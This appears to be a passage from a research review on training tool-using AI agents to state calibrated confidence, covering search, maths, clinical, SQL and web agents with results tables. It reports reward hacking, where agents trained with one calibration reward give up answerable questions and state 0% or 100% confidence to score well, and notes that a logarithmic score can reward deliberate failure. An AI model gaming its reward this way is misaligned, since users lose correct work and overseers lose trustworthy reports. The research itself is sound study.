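But the model in these experiments can't look for missing evidence. When a HotpotQA passage is missing, the best it can do is guess and state a low confidence. An agent with the double-charge ticket can open the billing records instead, so it has to learn when to keep looking and when to submit an answer despite its doubts. A reward for calibration could lead it to stop early and accurately report 40% confidence, or to search longer because a better-supported answer earns more reward.

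The outputs are also short, so the reward applies to only a few steps of reasoning. In a long episode, the same reward applies to many tool calls, and the confidence has to reflect a search that went wrong twenty steps earlier or a tool that returned stale data. None of the models in these studies had more than 9 billion parameters, and none was trained in an environment that changed in response to its actions. The accuracy result is the least safe to generalize, since Xuan and colleagues saw accuracy fall when they trained several search agents with RLCR's reward.

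## What has training achieved with agents that use tools?

Tools give an agent evidence it would otherwise lack, but they don't always make its confidence more accurate. In 2025, the developers of two benchmarks for web-browsing agents reported that agents with search had larger calibration errors than language models without it. In a pilot study published in January 2026, Xuan and colleagues compared search with a code interpreter and found that the two tools moved confidence in opposite directions.

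### Before any calibration training

The pilot study tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in three settings: answering from memory, using a tool described in the prompt, and using the tool after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness. The tool was search for factual questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and Python for competition mathematics. The table gives the model's average confidence on wrong answers, counting only questions it got wrong in all three settings.

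| Question set | No tool | Tool, prompted | Tool, correctness-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (code) | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A faulty program often crashes, which shows that something is wrong. A search engine nearly always returns passages, whether or not they answer the question, and the agent may treat having searched as a reason to be sure.

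One of their examples is the question of when Bombay's name changed to Mumbai, for which the answer key gives 1995. The model answered May 1996 from memory, with 80% confidence. The search engine then returned one passage that dated the change to November 1995 and another that dated it to March 1996. The prompted agent chose March 1996 with 95% confidence and the correctness-trained agent chose it with 100%, although both had received the conflicting passages.

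The explanation is plausible, but the pilot study doesn't test it directly. It pairs search with trivia and code with mathematics, so the difference could come from the type of question rather than the tool. On Natural Questions, about two thirds of the rise came from the correctness-only training and the rest from adding search. Xuan and colleagues also ran the prompted comparison on a 72-billion-parameter model. The shifts were in the same directions but smaller, from 0.908 to 0.914 on Natural Questions and from 0.962 to 0.944 on MATH-500.

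Using code didn't make the model well calibrated either. Its confidence on wrong answers still averaged 0.89, which is far too high. On one AIME problem, the prompted agent's program failed with a syntax error, and the agent submitted 0 as its answer with 85% confidence.

### Rewarding confidence in search agents

Xuan and colleagues then trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with a framework called Calibration Agentic RL (CAR). The agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, trained on a mix of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and stated a confidence with each final answer. The baseline was Search-R1, an existing method that rewards correct answers and formatting. CAR replaces the correctness reward with one of three alternatives: RLCR's reward, the same reward with a Brier weight of 1/3, or MSCR, which gives any correct answer more reward than any wrong one. The researchers tested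 how well the results carried over to unfamiliar questions with SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 checked factual questions.

| Model | Reward | Natural Questions accuracy | Natural Questions ECE | SimpleQA-verified accuracy | SimpleQA-verified ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Correctness-only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 34.8% | 0.610 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | RLCR | 22.3% | 0.091 | 21.2% | 0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MSCR | 45.5% | 0.303 | 36.6% | 0.192 |
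| Qwen3-4B | Correctness-only | 45.7% | 0.452 | 42.2% | 0.287 |
| Qwen3-4B | RLCR | 28.5% | 0.115 | 33.1% | 0.036 |
| Qwen3-4B | MSCR | 45.5% | 0.272 | 41.8% | 0.106 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness-only | 61.1% | 0.363 | 40.7% | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 65.2% | 0.221 | 24.4% | 0.050 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MSCR | 69.3% | 0.238 | 40.9% | 0.150 |

RLCR's reward gave the 3B agent by far the lowest ECE on Natural Questions, but it also halved the agent's accuracy. The agent seems to have stated only 0% or 100% confidence. Its Brier score and ECE were both 0.091, and the two are equal when an agent uses only those confidence levels, because each is then the share of answers given the wrong level. If all of those answers were incorrect and stated at 100%, AUROC would be 0.941, exactly the value Xuan and colleagues report.

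Out of 100 questions, the agent seems to have answered 22 correctly with full confidence, 9 wrongly with full confidence, and 69 wrongly with zero confidence. The agent trained for correctness got 43 right, so the model could probably have answered about 20 of those 69 correctly. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking.

The lost accuracy wasn't always worthwhile, even when measured by RLCR's own reward, which averages out to accuracy minus the Brier score. On Natural Questions, the 3B agent trained with RLCR averages 0.13, while the one trained with MSCR averages 0.15. On HotpotQA, the RLCR agent averages 0.10 and the MSCR agent almost zero.

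On Natural Questions, training the 7B model with RLCR's reward raised its accuracy by four points. Its ECE was slightly lower than with MSCR, and its AUROC was higher, at 0.69 against 0.64. But its accuracy fell from 54.8% to 48.7% on HotpotQA and by 16 points on SimpleQA-verified, which testing on Natural Questions alone would not have revealed.

MSCR avoided the loss of accuracy, apart from drops of less than a point with the 4B model. Its calibration was much weaker, and the 3B agent's confidence was still about 30 points off on average. On both training datasets, all three MSCR agents had worse Brier scores than they would have had by reporting their average accuracy every time. On SimpleQA-verified, their scores were better than that constant confidence would have given. The grading may explain part of this difference, because training required an exact match with the answer key, whereas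 GPT-5-mini judged the SimpleQA-verified answers and could accept different wording.

The MSCR agent's answer to the Mumbai question shows a related weakness. The agent searched twice, submitted the March 1996 date and stated 0% confidence. The grader rejected the date, so 0% was better than 100%. But two sources supported the date and one contradicted it, so a careful reader would not have ruled it out.

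Xuan and colleagues conclude that MSCR works better than the Brier reward with a weight of 1/3. MSCR did slightly better on all three models, by up to 4 points of accuracy and 0.04 of ECE. But they set both MSCR weights to 0.5, so the two rewards differ only in scale, which the usual version of GRPO removes. Chance may explain the gap, or the format penalty may have weighed less against MSCR's larger reward. Differences of this size between two trained agents are therefore weak evidence about the rewards. On Natural Questions, the two smaller models dropped by 17 to 21 points under RLCR's reward, which is a much larger difference.

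They also varied the two MSCR weights on the 3B model. On SimpleQA-verified, ECE was 0.16 and 0.18 with a heavier penalty for confident failures, 0.19 with equal weights, and 0.23 and 0.26 with a heavier bonus for confident successes. This order would be expected if the agents were still overconfident, because a heavier penalty lowers the reported confidence that earns the most reward. ECE on the training datasets didn't follow the same order. No setting caused accuracy to collapse.

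Two simpler remedies improved the 3B agent's calibration only slightly. Temperature scaling, which softens all stated confidences by one formula after training, lowered ECE on Natural Questions from 0.528 to 0.500. Xuan and colleagues set the temperature in advance instead of fitting it to data, so a fitted temperature might have done better. MASH, which penalises excessive searching, reached an ECE of 0.479.

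A short run with a 14-billion-parameter model suggests that the benefit isn't limited to small models. After 100 training steps, the agent trained with MSCR had an accuracy of 81.1% and an ECE of 0.15 on Natural Questions, compared with 75.4% and 0.20 for the correctness-trained agent.

### From a local search engine to the live web

Xuan and colleagues next connected the trained agents to a commercial web search service without retraining them. The table gives their results on SimpleQA-verified, with the correctness-trained agent first and the MSCR agent second in each cell.

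| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.2% → 76.2% | 0.213 → 0.175 | 0.66 → 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.3% → 85.0% | 0.140 → 0.034 | 0.83 → 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.3% → 71.0% | 0.204 → 0.176 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82.0% → 83.6% | 0.107 → 0.070 | 0.73 → 0.80 |

The MSCR agents had a lower ECE in every case, but the 4B and 7B models became worse at ranking their answers. A user would prefer the MSCR versions of these two models for estimating how many answers are right, but might not if they could recheck only the least certain tenth of the answers.

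Better search also reduced overconfidence without calibration training. The 3B agent trained for correctness had an ECE of 0.61 with the old copy of Wikipedia and 0.21 with live search, mainly because it was right more than twice as often. When an agent is nearly always certain, how well calibrated it looks rises and falls with how well its tools work.

The agents almost always failed on harder browsing questions. The correctness-trained 3B agent answered 2.3% of WebWalkerQA questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.87. After MSCR training, its accuracy was 3.0% and its ECE was 0.033, but stating 0% confidence on every question would have given an ECE of 0.030. Its low confidence was a useful warning that it would usually fail, but with an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, it didn't help identify the few correct answers. On BrowseComp, another hard browsing benchmark, the MSCR agent had an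 accuracy of 6.5%, an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.75, so its confidence did distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones to some extent.

### Mathematics with code

For mathematics, Xuan and colleagues trained the 3B model with MSCR in SimpleTIR, an existing framework for agents that run Python. The agent could state its confidence by calling a function in its program. Each table cell again lists the correctness-trained agent's result first.

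| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.0% → 76.9% | 0.151 → 0.057 | 0.62 → 0.64 |
| OlympiadBench | 45.6% → 47.1% | 0.437 → 0.327 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| AIME 2024 | 18.2% → 20.8% | 0.692 → 0.573 | 0.49 → 0.55 |
| AIME 2025 | 19.8% → 21.1% | 0.687 → 0.519 | 0.50 → 0.70 |
| AIME 2026 | 11.2% → 18.2% | 0.756 → 0.550 | 0.50 → 0.75 |

Calibration improved on every set, but the agent remained badly overconfident on the hardest problems. It solved about a fifth of the AIME problems with an ECE above 0.5, so its average confidence was probably still above 70%. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the model's reasoning ability limits its calibration, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the search agents were just as weak on WebWalkerQA and still learned to state low confidence. The mathematics agent could have lowered its ECE a great deal by reporting the same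 low confidence on every AIME problem.

### A clinical agent that decides when to stop testing

The search and mathematics agents state their confidence when they finish, so it can't affect what they do. Confidence is more useful to a diagnostic agent while it is still working, because each further test costs money and may change the diagnosis. In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that uses its confidence to decide whether to order another test.

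The study used the records of 2,400 hospital patients who had appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the colon) or pancreatitis. One 7-billion-parameter model plays two roles. In the hypothesis role, it takes the patient's record so far and outputs the most likely diagnosis, with a confidence from 0 to 10. In the decision role, it takes the record, the hypothesis and the confidence, then either orders a test or gives a final diagnosis. If it orders a test, the result is added to the record and both roles run again.

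Training rotates among three objectives:

- Supervised learning teaches the hypothesis role to name the correct diagnosis from partial records.
- GRPO trains its confidence with the logarithmic score from *Rewarding Doubt*, comparing each hypothesis with the patient's recorded diagnosis.
- GRPO trains the decision role with a fixed reward for a correct final diagnosis, a fixed penalty for a wrong one, and a deduction for the cost of every test.

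The logarithmic score alone can reward deliberate failure. The supervised objective should counteract this because it keeps pushing the hypothesis towards the correct diagnosis.

The decision role has to learn from its reward how confident the agent should be before it stops testing, because no rule sets that threshold. A test is worth ordering if it raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by enough to cover its cost, and the current confidence limits how large that increase can be. A scan can add at most 5 percentage points if the hypothesis is 95% likely to be right, but up to 50 if it is 50% likely. An overconfident hypothesis role would therefore lead the decision role to stop too early, unless the decision role learned to discount the reported confidence.

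| Agent | Mean accuracy over the four diseases | Average cost of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two roles, untrained | 64.5% | $1,522 |
| One role, untrained | 74.9% | $1,480 |
| Two roles, trained | 81.3% | $1,296 |
| Trained model given all available results | 92.8% | $3,793 |

Training made the agent more accurate and cheaper. The hypothesis role's ECE fell from 0.069 to 0.037, and its accuracy rose from 75.7% to 81.9%. The agent's choice of tests also resembled normal practice. It most often ordered an ultrasound when its hypothesis was cholecystitis and a CT scan when its hypothesis was appendicitis.

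It's harder to tell how much the confidence contributed. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained the agent with and without the hypothesis role, leaving out the deduction for test costs in both cases. Mean accuracy was 82.3% with the role and 78.5% without it, and the tests cost about the same. But removing the role removes both the hypothesis and its confidence, so the gain could come entirely from having a good hypothesis to read. The hypothesis role was also fairly well calibrated before training, perhaps because it had only four diagnoses to choose from.

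The records contain only the results of tests that the patient's doctors ordered, so the agent can learn to skip unnecessary tests but not to try a sequence that no doctor used.

### Judging a database query after seeing the result

An agent can also assess its action after seeing the result. Zhu (2026), in *Closing the Reflection Gap*, studied agents that translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The agent writes a query, sees the result or an error message, and then writes 1 if it thinks the query answers the question and 0 if not. It can try again for up to six turns. The last 1 or 0 counts as its judgement of the whole episode.

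Zhu's method, RefGRPO, adds a bonus α to the reward when the agent's flag matches the outcome. If a query has probability p of being right, flagging it as right earns αp on average and flagging it as wrong earns α(1 − p). The best flag is therefore "right" whenever p is above 50%, so an agent that is 55% sure should give the same flag as one that is 99% sure. Zhu sets α to 0.1 for the first two thirds of training and to 0 afterwards. Even with the bonus, a failure earns at most 0.1 and a success earns at least 1, so the agent has no reason to fail on purpose.

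The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Share of "right" flags on wrong answers | Share of "wrong" flags on right answers | Flags that match the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 25.0% | 54.3% | 73.1% |
| Correctness-only | 75.1% | 22.8% | 44.4% | 76.2% |
| RefGRPO | 76.5% | 22.4% | 7.7% | 77.8% |

Zhu emphasises that underconfidence, the share of answers flagged as wrong that were actually right, fell from 44.4% to 7.7%. However, the agents flagged very few answers as wrong. The results for the individual benchmarks suggest that the correctness-trained agent flagged roughly 65 in every 1,000 answers as wrong, of which about 40 really were. The RefGRPO agent flagged only about 17, and all but one or two really were wrong. So RefGRPO nearly eliminated false alarms, but the agent also caught fewer than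 half as many of its mistakes. Both agents made well over 200 mistakes per 1,000 answers and marked most of them as right.

The results are more modest on another of Zhu's measures, how often an agent's flags match the outcome. An agent that flags every answer as right would match exactly as often as its answers are correct. The correctness-trained agent's flags beat that baseline by 1.1 points and the RefGRPO agent's by 1.3.

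RefGRPO helped more when a 3-billion-parameter agent had only one attempt at each query. In that setting, the advantage over always saying "right" grew from 7.2 to 9.5 points. With the bonus kept on throughout training, at least 98.7% of the agent's "wrong" flags were justified, up from 76.3%, and the agent caught 30.2% of its mistakes, up from 26.3%. The number of attempts probably matters because an agent with several turns can fix the mistakes it notices. The mistakes that remain are mostly queries that ran without error and returned plausible rows.

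SQL complicates the division between search and code. Xuan and colleagues group it with code interpreters, as a tool whose feedback limits overconfidence. An error message does show that a query is broken. But a database, like a search engine, will also return results for a query that answers the wrong question, so a normal result doesn't show that the query is right.

Zhu attributes the poor flags after correctness-only training to shared credit, because GRPO discourages an honest flag when the agent fails and reinforces a mistaken one when it succeeds. However, the last flag comes after the query has run, so these effects should largely cancel over many rollouts. The poor flags probably result more from a lack of guidance in the correctness-only reward than from the agent learning to flag badly.

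Accuracy rose by 1.4 points for the 7B model and by about 1 point or less for the smaller ones. For the 3B model with several turns, raising a constant bonus from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the accuracy of the flags from 76.5% to 77.4% but lowered task accuracy from 72.5% to 71.5%. Switching the bonus off for the last third of training gave the highest task accuracy, 72.9%, with flags about as accurate as under the smaller constant bonus.

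Zhu also used the flags as a substitute for the grader. In a further round of training, the agent earned a reward whenever it flagged its own answer as right, and only the tokens that did the task received credit. This raised accuracy from 67.1% to 69.9% for a partly trained RefGRPO agent, but only from 68.3% to 68.8% for a correctness-trained agent. The correctness-trained agent soon flagged nearly every answer as right, so nearly all its rollouts earned the same reward, which left few differences for GRPO to use in training.

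### What the confidence refers to

These experiments all score an agent's report against an outcome, but the report doesn't always describe the terminal action.

| Experiment | Terminal action | Outcome is 1 if | Report | What the report describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xuan and colleagues, search | Submitting an answer | The answer agrees with the key | 0 to 100 | The submitted answer |
| Xuan and colleagues, mathematics | Submitting an answer | The answer is correct | 0 to 100 | The submitted answer |
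| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Giving a diagnosis | It matches the patient's recorded diagnosis | 0 to 10 | The current hypothesis, at every step |
| Zhu | Running the last query | The query returns the correct result | 0 or 1 | The query, after its result |

Only Xuan and colleagues' agents state a probability for the action that ends the episode. The clinical agent gives a confidence for its current hypothesis but none for its final diagnosis. That confidence can be low even when the episode is likely to end well. For example, the agent might give appendicitis a 40% chance after reading the first notes, yet have an 80% chance of reaching the right diagnosis once it has ordered a scan. A doctor could use its confidence in the last hypothesis only if the decision role submitted the same diagnosis.

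Zhu's agent judges its query after seeing the result, so it has more information than an agent that must report beforehand. This works because reading from a database changes nothing, so a warning after the query still comes in time. The support agent with the double-charge ticket could check its billing searches in the same way. But if it judged the refund only after paying it, the company would already have lost the money.

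## Can an agent be trained to foresee the outcome before its final action?

When an agent states its confidence with its final action, it judges finished work, with all the evidence it will get and an answer that won't change. Earlier in an episode, the agent has to make a forecast, because its chance of success still depends on what the tools return and what it does with the results, including whether it notices its own mistakes. A forecast can be more useful than a final judgement because it can come before the agent spends money or changes something it can't undo.

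The ideal confidence is still the chance of success given the history so far, so it changes as the agent learns more. Suppose the support agent has a 60% chance of resolving the double-charge ticket before it opens the billing records. There is a 40% chance that the records show a duplicate payment, which would raise the agent's chance of success to 90%, and a 60% chance that they are unclear, which would lower it to 40%. These two cases average to 60%, as they must, because an agent that expected its confidence to rise on average should already have raised it.

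An agent's honest forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.24 before it opens the records and 0.18 afterwards. Early confidence can therefore score worse than late confidence even if the agent is perfectly calibrated at both points.

### Why a good step says little about the outcome

Confidence in a step and confidence in the episode can move in opposite directions. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, describes how an agent can call a tool with a wrong argument, get a misleading result, and become more certain at the next step. Even small error rates add up when every step has to be right, so an agent that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time completes all 20 only 36% of the time. But in many tasks, an agent can recover from a mistake. If the support agent searches the wrong log, it loses one step and can still resolve the ticket.

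The same distinction matters for robots. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into motor commands. Zollo and Zemel define confidence as the chance that the task eventually succeeds, but they estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to its next movement. Those probabilities could be a reasonable proxy, since an unfamiliar scene should lower both them and the chance of success, but Zollo and Zemel treat this as a hypothesis to test.

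Training forecasts also requires deciding how to label the steps of a failed episode. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) labels steps as sound until the first critical error that the agent never corrects. Hathidara labels every step with the episode's outcome. If the support agent opens the right records and then misreads them, opening the records counts as sound under the first scheme and as part of a failure under the second. Labels based on errors teach a model to recognise that something has already gone wrong. To forecast, the model must learn how often episodes that begin this way end well, which outcome labels teach it.

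### Training on recorded episodes

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state, after every action, its confidence that the episode would succeed. The study used WebShop and two text-based environments, ALFWorld (household chores) and TextWorld (adventure games).

The offline experiments used recordings of the untrained model, one per game, cut off at various steps. At each cutoff, the model wrote eight versions of the next action, each with a confidence. It earned reward for repeating the recorded action, for a readable confidence tag, and for a confidence close to the recorded outcome. The model never continued a game from its own actions, so it learned to forecast the untrained agent's episodes rather than its own.

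After training, AUROC was higher in all three environments. The 10% of steps with the highest confidence were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to come from successful episodes, compared with between 1.1 and 1.6 times before training. Some of the improvement came from better formatting, because a missing tag counted as 50% confidence. If only steps with a readable tag are counted, the untrained model's AUROC was 0.61 on ALFWorld and 0.62 on TextWorld, rather than the 0.52 and 0.58 in the table below.

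An agent could also predict the outcome much more simply, by lowering its confidence as the episode goes on. A successful episode ends when the agent solves the task, while a failing one often runs until the step limit, so late steps come mostly from failures and this rule alone could rank steps well. Hathidara tested this with a predictor that saw only the step number and the length of the model's output.

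| Environment | Confidence, untrained | Confidence, trained | Step number and length alone | Trained confidence, adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

On ALFWorld and TextWorld, the simple predictor beat the trained confidence. The last column shows AUROC after adjusting for step number and output length. With the same adjustment, the untrained model scores 0.48 to 0.53, so training did add some information beyond the agent's position in the episode. The WebShop result is the strongest, but it is based on only about 20 successes, and its 95% interval is 0.77 to 0.91.

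Hathidara also compared stated confidence with the model's token probabilities. Before training, the model's average certainty about its tokens predicted success better than its stated confidence did in all three environments. Training reversed this, partly because it made the model nearly certain of almost every token. On TextWorld and WebShop, the steps where the model was most certain of its tokens became more likely to fail.

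### Training a live agent

In the live experiments, the agent attempted each ALFWorld task six times, with up to 30 steps per attempt, and learned from its own episodes. Hathidara compared four confidence rewards with a control that rewarded only task success and a readable tag.

All four confidence rewards include a small extra term. Two use a spread term, 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which keeps confidence away from 0 and 1. The other two use a dispersion term, which rewards confidence that differs from the average for that task. Balanced versions of the Brier score give successes and failures equal total weight within each group of attempts.

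| Training | Episodes solved | ECE, all steps | Brier, all steps | AUROC, first three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 0.419 | 0.250 | 0.689 |
| Control | 18.8% | 0.429 | 0.253 | 0.708 |
| Brier + spread | 19.4% | 0.115 | 0.052 | 0.761 |
| Balanced Brier + spread | 19.7% | 0.114 | 0.054 | 0.765 |
| Brier + dispersion | 18.9% | 0.054 | 0.044 | 0.790 |
| Balanced Brier + dispersion | 20.3% | 0.053 | 0.047 | 0.737 |

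ECE fell sharply while task success stayed near 20%, but much of the improvement came from learning that most steps belong to failures. The untrained agent solved 20.1% of its episodes, but only 5.7% of its steps came from those episodes because they were shorter on average (about seven steps, if every failure lasted 30). Average confidence fell from 47.5% for the untrained agent to between 8% and 16% for the trained agents.

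The Brier scores show that this is weak evidence about individual steps. Depending on the agent, between 4.6% and 5.7% of steps came from successful episodes. An agent that reported its own percentage as its confidence at every step would have a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054, the same range as the trained agents. In the first three steps, the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157, slightly better than the 0.151 to 0.162 from a constant report.

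Some of the remaining calibration error probably comes from the spread term, which makes the reward improper. With the ordinary Brier score and this term, the best report is (p + 0.2) / 1.4, so an agent that is certain to fail should state 14%. This may be why both agents trained with the spread term stated about 16% on average and had an ECE of about 0.11, twice that of the agents trained with dispersion. Balancing also distorts the reward. If a group contains both successes and failures, the best single confidence for all six attempts is 50%, whether one succeeded or five did.

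The AUROC column is better evidence of forecasting. Over the whole episode, step number alone had an AUROC of at least 0.82, higher than that of any trained agent's confidence. In the first three steps, step number scored 0.50, no better than chance, while the trained agents' confidence scored 0.74 to 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps where the trained agents were most confident, 56% to 66% came from successful episodes, compared with 49% before training and 47% for the control.

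### Task difficulty, depth and foresight

An agent can rank its steps correctly because it recognises an easy task, can tell how far the episode has run, or can tell that this attempt is going well. Hathidara calls the last of these attempt-level foresight. The distinction matters for how to respond to low confidence. If the task is too hard, another attempt will probably fail too, but if only this attempt has gone wrong, starting again may help.

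Suppose half of a company's tickets are password resets, which the agent resolves 90% of the time, and half are billing disputes, which it resolves 10% of the time. If it states 90% confidence on every reset and 10% on every dispute, it is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.90. But if it tries the same dispute six times and succeeds once, it states 10% every time. Its confidence can't identify the successful attempt, and its AUROC across attempts at any one ticket is 0.50.

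Hathidara therefore calculated AUROC in several ways. The between-task version gives every step of a task that task's average confidence, so it measures only how well the agent ranks tasks. The within-task version compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. A stricter version compares those attempts only at the same step number, so differences in depth can't affect the score. The next table shows the main results, including a column for confidence stated at the first step, before the environment has responded to any action.

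| Training | All tasks, first step | Between tasks, first three steps | Within a task, first three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.562 | 0.825 | 0.606 |
| Control | 0.568 | 0.858 | 0.571 |
| Brier + spread | 0.642 | 0.862 | 0.585 |
| Balanced Brier + spread | 0.697 | 0.856 | 0.657 |
| Brier + dispersion | 0.700 | 0.897 | 0.661 |
| Balanced Brier + dispersion | 0.670 | 0.848 | 0.587 |

Training helps most clearly at the first step. In a test on 64 tasks where the untrained agent always wrote its most likely response, it stated exactly 50% confidence at the first step every time. Its confidence began to reflect the task's difficulty only after the environment had responded. The trained agents ranked tasks somewhat better from the start. Within-task AUROC at the first step was no better than chance, as expected, because all attempts at a task begin with the same information and differ only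 in the first action.

The agent's confidence over the first three steps ranked whole tasks only slightly better after training. The between-task figure rose for all four rewards, but only the gain for Brier with dispersion was statistically significant. If the agent attempted only the half of tasks with the highest average early confidence, it would succeed on 36.2% of them without confidence training and 34.9% to 36.2% with it. The main change is that the agent recognises difficult tasks sooner.

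The within-task results don't show better foresight. Before running the experiments, Hathidara chose within-task AUROC over the first three steps as the main test, and none of the four rewards met the criterion. Two of the figures in the last column are higher than the untrained agent's, but they come from different sets of tasks, because a task counts only if the agent succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. On tasks that counted both before and after training, the estimated AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.09 under all four rewards, but every interval for the change included zero.

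These comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks each, so they can't rule out a modest improvement. Brier with dispersion beat the control on this measure by 0.13, but on just five tasks. Hathidara trained each live agent with only one random seed and reports about a hundred paired comparisons. Even if training had no effect, around five of their 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance.

The way GRPO compares attempts may explain why training favours knowledge about tasks. When all six attempts at a task fail, the confidence score pushes down every report on that task, including those at the first step. When some succeed and some fail, their first steps look alike, so the agent scores best by reporting the task's overall success rate. To do better, it would have to find early differences between attempts that predict the result.

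In TextWorld, training with the Brier score and the spread term produced one weak sign of foresight. The agent solved 26.2% of its tasks, up from 14.6%. Within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three, and both intervals excluded zero, but the gain had disappeared by the end of the episode. Over the first three steps, the trained agent's within-task AUROC was still only 0.51, compared with 0.48 for the untrained agent, so it was no better than chance at telling its successful attempts at a task from its failed ones. The control reached 0.52, so it is unclear whether the confidence score caused the gain.

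Hathidara also tried a 14-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld. Its overall AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, but the interval for the difference included zero. Live training on WebShop was inconclusive because the agent solved fewer than 2% of the tasks both before and after.

### Does the choice of score or algorithm matter?

Hathidara compared six confidence scores on the WebShop recordings. The ranking score rewards a step for having higher confidence than recent failures if its episode succeeded, or lower confidence than recent successes if it failed. The decision score rewards the agent for stating more than 50% confidence when success is more likely than failure, and less than 50% otherwise.

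| Confidence score | Strictly proper? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical | Yes | 0.882 |
| Brier | Yes | 0.864 |
| Ranking | No | 0.845 |
| Absolute error | No | 0.839 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 0.828 |
| Decision | No | 0.820 |
| None | – | 0.559 |

The six are not statistically distinguishable, so for ranking, having a confidence score matters more than which one is used. A proper rule still matters for calibration, because an agent trained on absolute error should learn to round its confidence to 0 or 1, which would hurt its calibration much more than its AUROC.

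The choice of training algorithm appeared to matter more. Using the ranking score and a spread term, Hathidara trained two runs with GRPO, which reached an AUROC of 0.61 and 0.68, and two with RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which reached 0.80 and 0.88. RLOO compares each sample with the average of the others instead of the average of the whole group. But with eight samples, this only multiplies every advantage by 8/7:

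rᵢ − (average of the other seven) = (8/7) · (rᵢ − average of all eight)

A difference this large probably has another cause, such as chance or how the two implementations scale the rewards. The spread term may also have hurt GRPO's performance. In a separate set of GRPO runs, AUROC fell from about 0.75 at the lowest weight on the term to 0.56 at the highest.

PPO failed because the model never learned to write a readable tag, and its AUROC was exactly 0.50. Hathidara attributes this to the critic, which started untrained and gave very noisy feedback in the first updates. The failure is therefore weak evidence about PPO with a working critic, with which Wu and colleagues obtained good confidence estimates on mathematics problems.

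### Early confidence in long web searches

Li and colleagues studied much longer episodes and measured when confidence becomes informative in agents with no special training in forecasting. They tested five open-weight models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on two sets of hard browsing questions and the text questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. Each agent tried every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt. To compare episodes of different lengths, the researchers measured progress as a percentage of the episode's final length and left out episodes shorter than 11 steps.

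Averaged over all models and question sets, AUROC was no higher than 0.60 halfway through, still below 0.70 at 90% progress, and 0.85 at the final step. Three of the models also attempted TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. The table shows the range across models.

| Progress | Research questions, five models | TerminalBench, three models |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.53–0.65 | 0.66–0.76 |
| 50% | 0.56–0.67 | 0.66–0.78 |
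| 70% | 0.53–0.65 | 0.71–0.78 |
| 100% | 0.82–0.88 | 0.79–0.87 |

Other ways of using the same data barely helped. Using the lowest confidence stated so far instead of the latest raised the halfway figure from 0.60 to 0.62, and classifiers that combined stated confidence with four measures based on token probabilities did no better than stated confidence alone. The agents were also badly overconfident, stating an average confidence of 77% halfway through but succeeding 31% of the time.

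Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. An agent's confidence in a line of search does little to predict whether its answer will be correct if it later drops that line. On BrowseComp, the English browsing set, 87% of episodes contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5 per episode. On TerminalBench, where commands leave lasting changes and starting again is harder, only half of the episodes contained a switch, and early confidence was more informative.

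Harder questions could lead to both more switching and poorer forecasts, so Li and colleagues repeated the analysis for one model within groups of easy, medium and hard questions. In all three groups, AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.57 just before the last switch and between 0.74 and 0.82 five steps after it. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the pattern. But steps after the last switch are also closer to the end, when the agent may have found its answer, so the forecasts could have improved because the agent had more evidence rather than because it had settled on a path.

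The prompts' wording may also have contributed, since they asked about the next search or the current path rather than the whole episode. An agent following a poor lead but with better ones left could honestly give its current path a 10% chance of success and the episode a 60% chance. Switching paths would weaken the link between such reports and the episode's outcome, even if every report were accurate.

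### Do the two studies conflict?

Hathidara trained an agent to predict its own failure, which made its early confidence a better guide to the outcome. The improvement came mainly from recognising difficult tasks earlier, in episodes of at most 30 steps. Li and colleagues claim in their title that early uncertainty cannot predict failure in long-horizon agents, but they tested agents without training them to forecast. Their results show that early confidence is usually a poor guide by default, and leave open whether training can improve it.

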